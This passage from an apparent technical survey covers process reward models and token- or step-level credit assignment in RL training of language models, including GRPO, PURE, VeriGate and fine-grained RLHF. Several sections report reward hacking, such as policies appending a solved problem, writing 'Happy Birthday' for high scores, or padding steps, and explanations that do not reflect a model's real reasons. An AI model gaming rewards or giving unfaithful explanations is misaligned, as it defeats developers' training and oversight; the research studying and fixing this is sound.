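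Fan and colleagues' explanation for the result is that checking a solution's steps helps the model judge whether the solution is right. Responses with more accurate checks therefore earn the reward more often, and training makes such checks more likely. Two experiments support this. When the Instruct model printed its labels without an analysis, training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, from 47.5%. Training the same model to solve problems instead of judging solutions left its F1 at 62.8%, so the gain does not come from better mathematics alone.

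They also prove a lower bound on how much the analysis reveals about the steps, measured in bits:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the analysis, Y the true step labels, D whether the final answer is right, and R the model's internal state before it writes. The first term on the right is the model's uncertainty about the outcome before writing. The second, h(e), depends on the model's error rate e after writing. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If the initial uncertainty is 0.90 bits, the error rate is 10% and the remaining uncertainty is 0.20 bits, the analysis must carry at least 0.90 − 0.47 − 0.20 = 0.23 bits about the steps.

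This bound is too weak to explain the ProcessBench scores. Since D has only two values, the right side cannot exceed one bit. Finding the first error in an eight-step solution, or finding that there is none, means choosing among nine possibilities, which can take 3.2 bits. The bound also doesn't show whether the printed step labels match the analysis.

The method should fail when the first term is small or the last term is large. The first term is small if a model can guess the outcome without checking the steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may have learned to do this, since its outcome judgments kept improving while its F1 peaked early and then fell. The last term is large if correct steps don't determine the outcome. This is common when an AI agent uses tools, because it can fail by omitting an action without making any visible mistake. On a benchmark of such tasks, TIPS raised the Thinking model's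 accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics.

The dependence on the starting model may also explain why outcome filtering worked badly for ThinkPRM. That experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which may have been too weak to check steps reliably without guidance. It also trained the model to imitate a fixed set of checks, whereas GRPO lowers the probability of responses that reach the wrong verdict.

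### LeanPRM: labels from a proof checker

TIPS needs solutions with a known final answer, which a proof does not have. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets step labels for proofs from Lean, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. A Claude model proves a theorem in numbered steps and writes each step twice, as an ordinary sentence and as a Lean command. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the proof. Lean then runs the commands in order. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later steps count as incorrect. The verifier sees only the ordinary sentences, both in training and in use.

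The dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps. It covers only theorems that someone had already stated in Lean, and 98% come from two collections, mostly of algebra, inequalities, number theory and existence problems. The verifier can take any written proof as input, but it was trained on a narrow range of subjects and on the mistakes of one family of models.

Lean checks the formal proof exactly, but its result may not hold for the sentence beside it, because a command can fail even when the mathematics is sound. A second model call is meant to separate these failures from mathematical errors. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. The researchers then removed the failure types that mostly reflected Lean's requirements. In the two largest remaining types, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps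 sound, so a substantial share of the "incorrect" labels may be wrong.

They trained Qwen3-4B to write an analysis and then label every step, using GRPO with a reward based on both the step labels and the overall verdict. A second copy got the same training on PRM800K. Each test below measures accuracy differently, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Untrained | PRM800K labels | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1, prompted |
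|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out proofs from LeanPRM | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% | 78.3% |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% | 86.0% |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% | 85.4% |
| PRMBench | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% | 48.6% |
| ProcessBench | 74.3% | 83.0% | 74.9% | 84.7% |

The Lean-trained verifier transfers well to Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, which contain difficult proofs by other models, but barely improves on ProcessBench, which has shorter solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that the labeling rules are partly responsible, since Lean rejects a true but unjustified step that ProcessBench may accept. When selecting from 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem, the verifier picked a correct proof only 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

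PRM800K consists of problems with short answers, so the advantage on proofs may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels being better than human ones. Separating these explanations would require labeling the same proofs another way, for instance with a model judge.

In the ProcessBench row, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 74.3%, while the closely related Thinking model scored 60.3% in the TIPS tests, which used a different prompt. Part of the 25-point gain from TIPS may therefore come from the model learning to give a complete, usable verdict, a problem that ThinkPRM's fine-tuning also addressed.

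### The cost of a written check

A classifier reads a solution once and generates no text. In the TIPS experiments, the Instruct model's responses averaged 1,829 tokens with an analysis and 48 without one. At that length, choosing among 64 solutions with eight analyses of each would take about 940,000 tokens per problem. The same number of tokens would be enough for almost 1,900 more solutions if each were 500 tokens long.

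Whether the checks are worth using depends on how many tokens are available. On a set of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than using GenPRM when tokens were limited, but devoting more tokens to GenPRM worked better when there were many.

Longer checks are not always better. Khalifa and colleagues examined untrained judges and found that accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones often reached 7,000 or 8,000.

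Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found a case where writing out reasons slightly lowered a PRM's accuracy but made it a better reward for reinforcement learning. They trained two PRMs from an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model, using step labels from a vote over 16 written checks. The version that printed only its verdicts scored 67.5% on ProcessBench, and the version that also explained them scored 65.7%. Policies trained with the explaining version averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the verdict-only version and 43.9% when the reward came from checking against the known answer.

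Written checks did not prevent reward hacking. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM scored that problem instead and gave the maximum reward, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero. Restricting the format of answers stopped this.

### Do the written reasons determine the verdict?

A written check is useful to a person only if it gives the real reasons for the verdict, or at least sound ones. GenPRM's experiments show that text before the verdict can change it. When the model wrote only code, showing it the program's output raised its F1 from 64.2% to 69.6%. When it had also written an analysis, the output raised F1 by only 0.6 points, which suggests that the analysis had usually determined the verdict already.

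That effect is an average, and individual explanations can still be wrong. Two annotators examined TIPS's checks of 60 solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47, but its explanation of the error was wrong in nine of those.

Rewarding only the outcome may weaken the link further. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at each token and measured how much its probability of giving the same answer changed. If the probability barely moves, the model had in effect chosen its answer before reasoning. After outcome-only training on 40 tasks, this measure of dependence had fallen on 19, and on 18 it was close to zero. These were puzzles and calculations that the model could often learn to solve without reasoning. Verification in TIPS seems different, since the model did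 much worse when it wrote no analysis. Yu and colleagues restored the dependence on reasoning, without lowering accuracy, by adding a reward for it.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had language models compare two summaries and changed only the labels saying which kind of system had written each. The models' explanations shifted towards the false labels even when their choice of summary did not change. The effect was smaller when the models first wrote down their evidence and then scored the summaries from those notes alone.

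A model can represent the correct verdict internally while writing an explanation of something else. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models so that a small added network could recover a program checker's result from the internal representation of their explanations. On a coding task, the network recovered the result 98.6% of the time, but the explanations, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms.

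*Judging the Justification* (2026) proposes training on the reasons given for a verdict. When several sampled judgments reach the same correct verdict, the method prefers those whose reasons are valid and support it. This improved both the verdicts and the reasons. Valid reasons make a check easier for a person to rely on, but they may not be what led the model to its verdict.

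## DeepSeek-R1 and the difficulty of optimizing step scores

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it had trained without a process reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its technical report, describes an experimental version called R1-Zero, which learned from two equally weighted rewards, one for a right answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. A program compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran code against tests. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check and revise its work.

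DeepSeek also avoided outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. It considered any learned reward model too easy to exploit in a long training run and thought it would take too many resources to keep retraining one. It did use learned reward models for requests that no program can check, such as creative writing, and trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. But it added these requests only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

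### DeepSeek's three objections

DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and reports three problems with them.

Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. A grade-school solution divides naturally into lines, but a long chain of thought contains false starts, checks and changes of plan. The policy may also control where the boundaries fall. *ExpRL* (2026) treated each heading in an answer as the start of a step. After training on process rewards, many answers had one heading or none. The paper attributes this mainly to a length penalty, since the number of steps stayed much more varied in another model trained without it.

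Steps are also hard to label. DeepSeek found that automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and that human labeling does not scale. Long reasoning makes labeling harder, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote. DeepSeek makes this point about PPO's value network, which has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, but it applies equally to rollout labels.

Finally, DeepSeek concluded that a learned step scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the process. Math-Shepherd's experiments had shown a milder version of this problem, since its PRM no longer helped choose solutions once the policy had improved.

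DeepSeek gives no accuracy figures for its PRM trials and cautions that its failures do not prove PRMs cannot work. It still considers them good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. The rule-based rewards it used instead also have a limited range. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

### GRPO and equal credit for every token

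R1's training algorithm is GRPO, the group-based method that TIPS also used. It comes from an earlier DeepSeek project, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the gap between an answer's reward and the group's average is also divided by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The group's mean replaces PPO's value network, which is usually about as large as the policy.

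For each token, GRPO then maximises

min( ρ · Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ )

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. A KL penalty also keeps the policy near the reference model. In R1's training, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy moved but not how far it could eventually go.

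Every token in an answer gets the same Aᵢ, so the correct steps in a wrong answer are penalised as much as the mistake. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) found that, of 3,000 wrong answers sampled during training, 88% contained at least one correct step, and the part before the first error made up 34% of the reasoning on average.

DeepSeekMath also included a process form of GRPO. A PRM scores every step, and the algorithm normalises these scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.0, their tokens get advantages of 0, −0.5 and −1.0, so the last step gets the largest penalty.

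When DeepSeek compared the two forms on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the process form did better. This does not contradict its later decision for R1, because both forms used learned reward models and neither was compared with a direct check of the final answer. DeepSeekMath's main training run also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 at first and 65,536 later.

### How summed scores reward padding

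Summing step scores rewards padding, because every harmless step adds to the total. A step that attempts the hard part risks a low score, so the policy can score higher by restating the question or stating a plan. Normalising the scores does not remove this incentive. If the group's steps average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a harmless step that scores 0.9 still adds 1 to the total.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on a solution from one of the paper's training runs. The first three steps are preliminary thinking, and the other six solve the problem. The table compares summed credit with the paper's alternative, which credits a solution by its worst step. The table omits the baseline subtracted during training.

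| Step | PRM score | Summed credit | Worst-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

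Summed credit favours all three thinking steps and penalises every solving step, including step 4, which the PRM scored at 0.90. A policy that trains on many such examples learns to produce thinking steps without ever solving the problem.

### PURE: credit by the worst step

In the method of Cheng and colleagues, called PURE, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. Padding no longer pays. At 0.9 each, 5 harmless steps and 20 both earn 0.9, whereas summing pays 4.5 and 18. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum that multiplies each score r by a weight:

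weight = exp(−r / T) / ( sum of exp(−r / T) over all steps )

The usual code then sums the weighted scores. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, step 7 in the table gets 82% of the weight and step 5 gets 15%.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM they had fitted to PRM800K. On the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, summed credit caused training to collapse at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With worst-step credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with worst-step credit in all runs that used step scores.

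| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final-answer checks | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on final-answer checks and reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two worked best, but its largest lead, 5 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the model solved 33 of 40 problems instead of 24. Each result comes from the best checkpoint saved during training, which inflates every method's results.

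In the published *Logs of PURE*, however, summed credit also trained stably when all 8,000 problems had known answers. It reached 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for worst-step credit. The choice between them therefore seems to matter most when few final answers are available to check.

Worst-step credit delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Every run that used only step scores eventually failed this way, one of them at training step 270. The policy learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scored these replies highly because it processes text from left to right and had no information about whether a solution would follow. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented the reward hacking.

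Other hacks depended on the details of training. One choice of baseline penalised answers with more steps, so the policy wrote a single very long step. In a run with doubled step scores, the policy began producing long, repetitive answers that still passed the final-answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

Crediting only the worst step also gives a policy no credit for correcting a mistake, while the mistake still lowers the credit of everything before it. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Step-GRPO* that taking the minimum can put too much weight on detours. This matters for models like R1, which often revise their reasoning.

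Another remedy is to reward changes in progress, as potential-based shaping does. *ViStep-RL* (2026) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter agent that works with images. Rewarding total progress at every step credited the agent repeatedly for the same achievement, and the agent completed 22.6% of 500 tasks under the strict measure. Rewarding only the change in progress raised this to 25.8%.

### VeriGate: step scores only when every answer fails

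Final-answer checks also have a weakness: if all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the rewards. With a 5% chance of success per answer, this happens to 66% of groups of eight. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often it happens on MATH with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, 45.6% of prompts produced no right answer, and after one pass of GRPO, 39.9% still produced none.

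VeriGate uses step scores only for these groups. If a group has both right and wrong answers, the update is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, a PRM scores the steps, and each step's credit c is the sum of its own score and all later ones. The advantage is

A = ( c − mean of c in the group ) / ( standard deviation of c in the group )

where the mean and standard deviation cover every step of every answer. If all the answers are right, there is no update. Gan and colleagues had used a similar rule in their reinforcement-learning test.

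Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen models on MATH, using step scores from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks. "Product" means the researchers multiplied the step scores to get one reward for the whole answer.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant without step scores | 26.6% |
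| Product, on every prompt | 10.0% |
| Product, only when every answer fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, on every prompt | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without credit for later steps | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate made the largest difference. Restricting the product to groups with no right answer raised the result from 10.0% to 26.7%, and giving credit step by step added only 1.1 points. VeriGate beat Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, by 1.2 points.

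For the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two models, but these are averages of relative gains, so solving three AIME problems instead of two, for example, counts as a 50% improvement.

The VeriGate paper also proves that the method's advantages do not change if every credit in a group rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor. A policy therefore gains nothing from a style that inflates all credits equally, but it can still gain from padding, which affects some credits more than others. For example, if a group contains two wrong answers, one with two steps and one with four, and every step scores 0.9, the first step of the longer answer gets an advantage of +1.72 and the first step of the shorter one gets −0.16. VeriGate limits the incentive to pad mainly by using step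 scores on fewer prompts.

On hard prompts, the policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's PRM. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, so it had adapted less to the quirks of the training PRM. Both policies still gave the right answer less than 2% of the time, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score did not come with more solved problems.

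### Learning token values from other attempts

Accurate token values would assign credit to every token without step boundaries or step labels. PPO's value network is meant to estimate them, but its input is only the prompt and the answer so far, so it must infer both the right answer and how the policy is likely to continue. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* makes this easier by also giving the value model other attempts at the same problem and their rewards.

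If 12 of 32 attempts succeeded, the value at the start is about 0.38. If most attempts that used a certain substitution failed, the value should fall when the current answer makes the same substitution. The policy's input never includes the other attempts, so it does not learn to depend on them.

The value model must not receive the attempt it is evaluating as input. When the researchers included that attempt and its reward, the model repeated the reward at every token. Its training loss fell to zero, but its predictions were useless for assigning credit.

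To measure accuracy, the researchers stopped 16 answers at nine points each and sampled eight rollouts from every point. In the middle third of an answer, where values are hardest to predict, the other attempts reduced the squared error from 0.29 to 0.12. The model's values also responded when the policy corrected itself. On one geometry problem, the value rose after the policy replaced its answer of 1 with 1/2.

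Whether such values improve the policy depends on a PPO setting called λ. When λ is close to 1, a token's advantage is roughly the final reward minus the value before the token, so it depends mostly on the final reward. When λ is 0, the advantage of every token before the last is V(after) − V(before), which depends entirely on the value model. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with both settings.

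| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, ordinary values, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO, ordinary values, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, in-context values, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| PPO, in-context values, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% |

Relying entirely on the value model's estimates ruined ordinary PPO's performance but gave the best result when the value model was also given other attempts. DeepSeek had found a similar weakness in ordinary value models. In its tests, PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, but raising λ to 1 made PPO nearly match it.

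The comparison with GRPO is somewhat uneven. Each method updated the policy on only 1,024 newly sampled answers, but the value model had already trained on a large dataset with 32 attempts per problem, which GRPO did not use. The ordinary value model trained on the same dataset, so comparing the two value models is fairer.

The method avoids DeepSeek's objections about defining and labeling steps, but the value model is still a learned scorer that a policy could exploit. The experiments did not properly test for such exploitation, because training was short and covered only mathematics. The researchers also kept the value model fixed, so its estimates would become less accurate as the policy changed.

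### What leading developers disclose

DeepSeek states explicitly that R1's reasoning rewards came from rules, with no step scores. OpenAI's release of PRM800K in 2023 does not show whether OpenAI trains its main models on step scores, since a developer can study them, or use them to select answers, without doing so.

Outside researchers describe step scores as uncommon in commercial training. Li and colleagues consider step scores less used in practice than GRPO-style methods, which they attribute to reward hacking and the cost of dense labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as widely used for reasoning models. But a developer that uses GRPO may still use step scores, because GRPO can take its rewards from a PRM, as it did in DeepSeekMath. None of these accounts establishes whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic uses step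 scores in 2026.

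## Fine-Grained RLHF: rewards for parts of an answer

Step scores suit mathematics because a solution has steps, and most steps are either right or wrong. Ordinary prose has no such steps, but it has the same credit-assignment problem. If an answer contains one false sentence among several good ones, a single score does not show which sentence to change.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark errors in the text itself. The task was to answer an ambiguous question from a set of supplied passages. Annotators marked three types of error:

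- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text;
- statements that are false or that the passages do not support;
- missing information, which applies to the answer as a whole.

Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which part of the answer contained it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, which score the relevance of each clause (splitting sentences at commas and semicolons), the factual accuracy of each sentence, and the completeness of the whole answer. The first two work like process reward models, returning +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". They trained the completeness model on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss.

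### Adding up the three rewards

During PPO training, the reward for token t is

reward(t) = Σ w_k · R_k(part ending at t) − β log( π / π_ref )

where k runs over the three reward models and w_k is the weight of each. A model contributes only when one of its parts ends at token t. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

In one example, a user asks whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The answer wrongly says that it takes longer, then correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there.

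| Sentence | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (false) | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.2 |
| Second (true) | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

The reward weights strongly affect what the policy writes. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer. It also raised the share of sentences accepted by the accuracy model from 76% to 86%, because the policy drew more on the passages. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and its completeness reward nearly tripled. Without the accuracy model, it tended to answer directly, ignore the passages and invent facts. Each reward model therefore limited how far the policy could exploit the others.

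When several rewards each score a whole answer, credit from some can outweigh a penalty from another. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) addresses this problem without span labels. It adds information from each reward's checker to the prompt, then removes one checker's information and measures how the model's predictions change. It applies that checker's reward mainly to the tokens whose predictions change most.

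### Comparison with a single preference reward

For the baseline, the same annotators compared four answers to each question, and the researchers trained one reward model on these preferences. Labeling spans in one answer took about six minutes per question, as did comparing four, while writing a good answer takes about 15.

The policies were versions of T5-large, a small model by later standards. Annotators found fewer errors of both marked types in answers from the policy trained on fine-grained rewards. They judged its answers more complete than the baseline's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the baseline's in 24.5%. With 200 test questions, that is 61 against 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

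The baseline's reward model also predicted the annotators' overall preferences only 57% of the time, while the completeness model was right on 71% of completeness comparisons. The advantage of fine-grained feedback may therefore come partly from asking narrower questions, which people answer more consistently, and not only from giving rewards more often.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the timing of the reward. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language, using scores from Perspective, a toxicity classifier. One policy received 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text at the end. The other received a reward after every sentence:

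reward = toxicity before the sentence − toxicity after it

When the sentence rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the total differs from the single reward only by a constant. Even so, the most toxic of four samples had an average toxicity of 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward, down from 0.192 before training. The sentence rewards also produced more fluent text, but they required an extra classifier call for each additional sentence.

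### Different token rewards with the same total

A developer who already has a reward model for whole answers could divide its score in a similar way, without collecting new labels. *RED* (2024) does this by giving each token a reward equal to the change in the model's score when that token is added to the text.

The difficulty is that the reward model has learned only from finished answers. Suppose it scores the boiling-water answer 1 and a rejected answer 0. The table shows three ways to divide the 1 between the two sentences of the boiling-water answer.

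| Reward for the false sentence | Reward for the true sentence | Total | Predicted chance of winning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the total reward, so it is the same for both rows, even though the first gives all the credit to the false sentence. Rewards of −3 and 4 would fit equally well. The same problem arises when the rewards are for tokens, whether there are two or two hundred.

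*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained on full answers can give any score to a partial one. More comparisons of full answers would not fix this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit even an unlimited number of such comparisons equally well.

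When several reward functions fit the same data, the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same best policy. Reward functions that agree on the total for each finished answer meet this condition, because they differ only by potential-based shaping. For example, a potential of 1 after the first sentence and 0 at the start and end turns the rewards (0, 1) into (1, 0).

The ambiguity matters more when a method relies directly on scores for unfinished text. In reward-guided generation, the language model stays fixed and a reward model adjusts the probability of each next token. If the reward model puts the whole reward on the last token, it gives no guidance before that token. Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on the openings of answers, assuming that each opening wins or loses as its full answer does. With enough data, the difference between two openings' scores determines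 the odds that an answer with the first opening would beat one with the second. RED doesn't retrain the reward model this way, so it relies on the assumption that the existing scores for partial answers are meaningful.

### Dividing the score by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun et al., 2024) introduces Attention Based Credit (ABC), which splits the reward model's score among an answer's tokens using the model's attention weights. These weights determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal summary of the text. ABC takes the weights from the last layer, at the position where the model computes its score, rescales them to sum to 1 over the answer, and gives each token that share of the score. If a four-token answer scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the tokens earn 0.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

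ABC divides the score among the tokens according to attention, on the assumption that the tokens with the most attention are the ones responsible for the score. The total reward stays the same, so the best policy doesn't change. The table shows the average reward during training when the researchers gave the whole score at the end, split it evenly over the tokens, or divided it according to attention.

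| Task and policy | At the end | Even split | By attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the even split accounts for 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain, so spreading the reward across the answer mattered more than using attention to divide it. Attention made a larger difference on film reviews, where the even split did worse than a single reward at the end. The same reward models that trained the policies produced these scores, but an AI judge also preferred ABC's dialogue answers to the ordinary policy's 69% of the time.

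Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If the boiling-water answer scores 1, ABC rewards the false sentence as well as the true one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest other attribution methods that can detect negative contributions but require more computation.

### Learning a score for each segment

A developer can train the reward model to score parts of an answer from the start, instead of dividing up a finished score. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, using ordinary preferences between whole answers. They argue that single tokens are too small to score, since many are word fragments whose contribution depends on what follows.

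They split each answer at points where the next token is hard to predict. Before training the reward model, they run a fine-tuned language model over each answer and measure the entropy of its predictions, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. A token starts a new segment if the entropy at that point is above 1.75. For example, "pines" is easy to predict after "bristlecone", so the two words would normally stay in one segment.

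The reward model scores every segment, and the average of these scores goes into the Bradley-Terry loss:

e(y) = ( r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ) / T

loss = −log σ( e(w) − e(l) )

where T is the number of segments, w the preferred answer and l the rejected one. If the preferred answer's segments score 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6, and the rejected answer's score 0.4 and 0.0, the averages are 0.6 and 0.2. The predicted chance that the first answer wins is 60%, and the loss is 0.51.

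Summing positive scores instead would favour longer answers, as it does with step scores. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) points out the same problem for token rewards.

Segment scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average, so averaging does not solve the identification problem. In practice, using one network to score all the segments in the dataset helps separate them. If segments that contradict the question appear mostly in rejected answers, the network can learn to give similar segments low scores elsewhere. The method therefore assumes that similar segments should get similar scores and that an answer is as good as its average segment.

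PPO, however, maximises the sum of the segment rewards, which could again encourage longer answers. Yin and colleagues subtract from each segment's score the average for segments at the same relative position in an answer, then divide by the standard deviation at that position. Without this adjustment, the trained policy wrote longer answers, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.6% instead of 31.1%. They also spread each segment's reward evenly over its tokens.

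The table compares policies trained with rewards for different units of text. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2, Phi-3-mini | Arena-Hard, Phi-3-mini | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.9% | 25.1% | 16.3% | 10.4% |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | – | – |
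| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 23.8% | 26.0% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 25.1% | 30.4% |

Segment rewards did best on both models. Token rewards clearly beat whole-answer rewards on Llama but not on Phi-3-mini, so smaller units are not always better.

Yin and colleagues also tried scoring each segment with the ordinary whole-answer reward model. The resulting Phi-3-mini policy scored 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.1% on Arena-Hard, well below the untrained model, and its answers were less than half as long. This fits the theorem of Rashid and colleagues, since that reward model had not been trained in a way that made its scores for partial answers reliable.

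*Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cuts the text where the token rewards change sharply, then trains only on segments whose reward has the same sign as the whole answer's. If the token rewards identify a false sentence in a good answer, the method would leave that sentence out of training instead of rewarding it. The method raised win rates by about 10% over ordinary training.

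### S2T-RLHF: from sentences to tokens

In *S2T-RLHF* (July 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that dividing a noisy whole-answer score too finely can amplify the noise. Their method keeps the existing reward model and divides its score in two stages.

1. It deletes one word at a time from a sentence, up to three times, and rescores the answer after each deletion. From the changes, it estimates an influence vector, which describes how changes in the sentence's meaning affect the score.
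2. A bargaining rule turns these vectors into shares of the reward, one for each sentence. If the vectors are all at right angles, each share is proportional to the vector's length, so a sentence with twice the influence gets twice the share.
3. A small network, trained along with the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

The method assumes that a sentence deserves credit in proportion to how strongly changes to its wording affect the score. In practice, the shares adjust the advantage A that PPO computes for the whole answer:

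token advantage = A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip( w / average w ) ]

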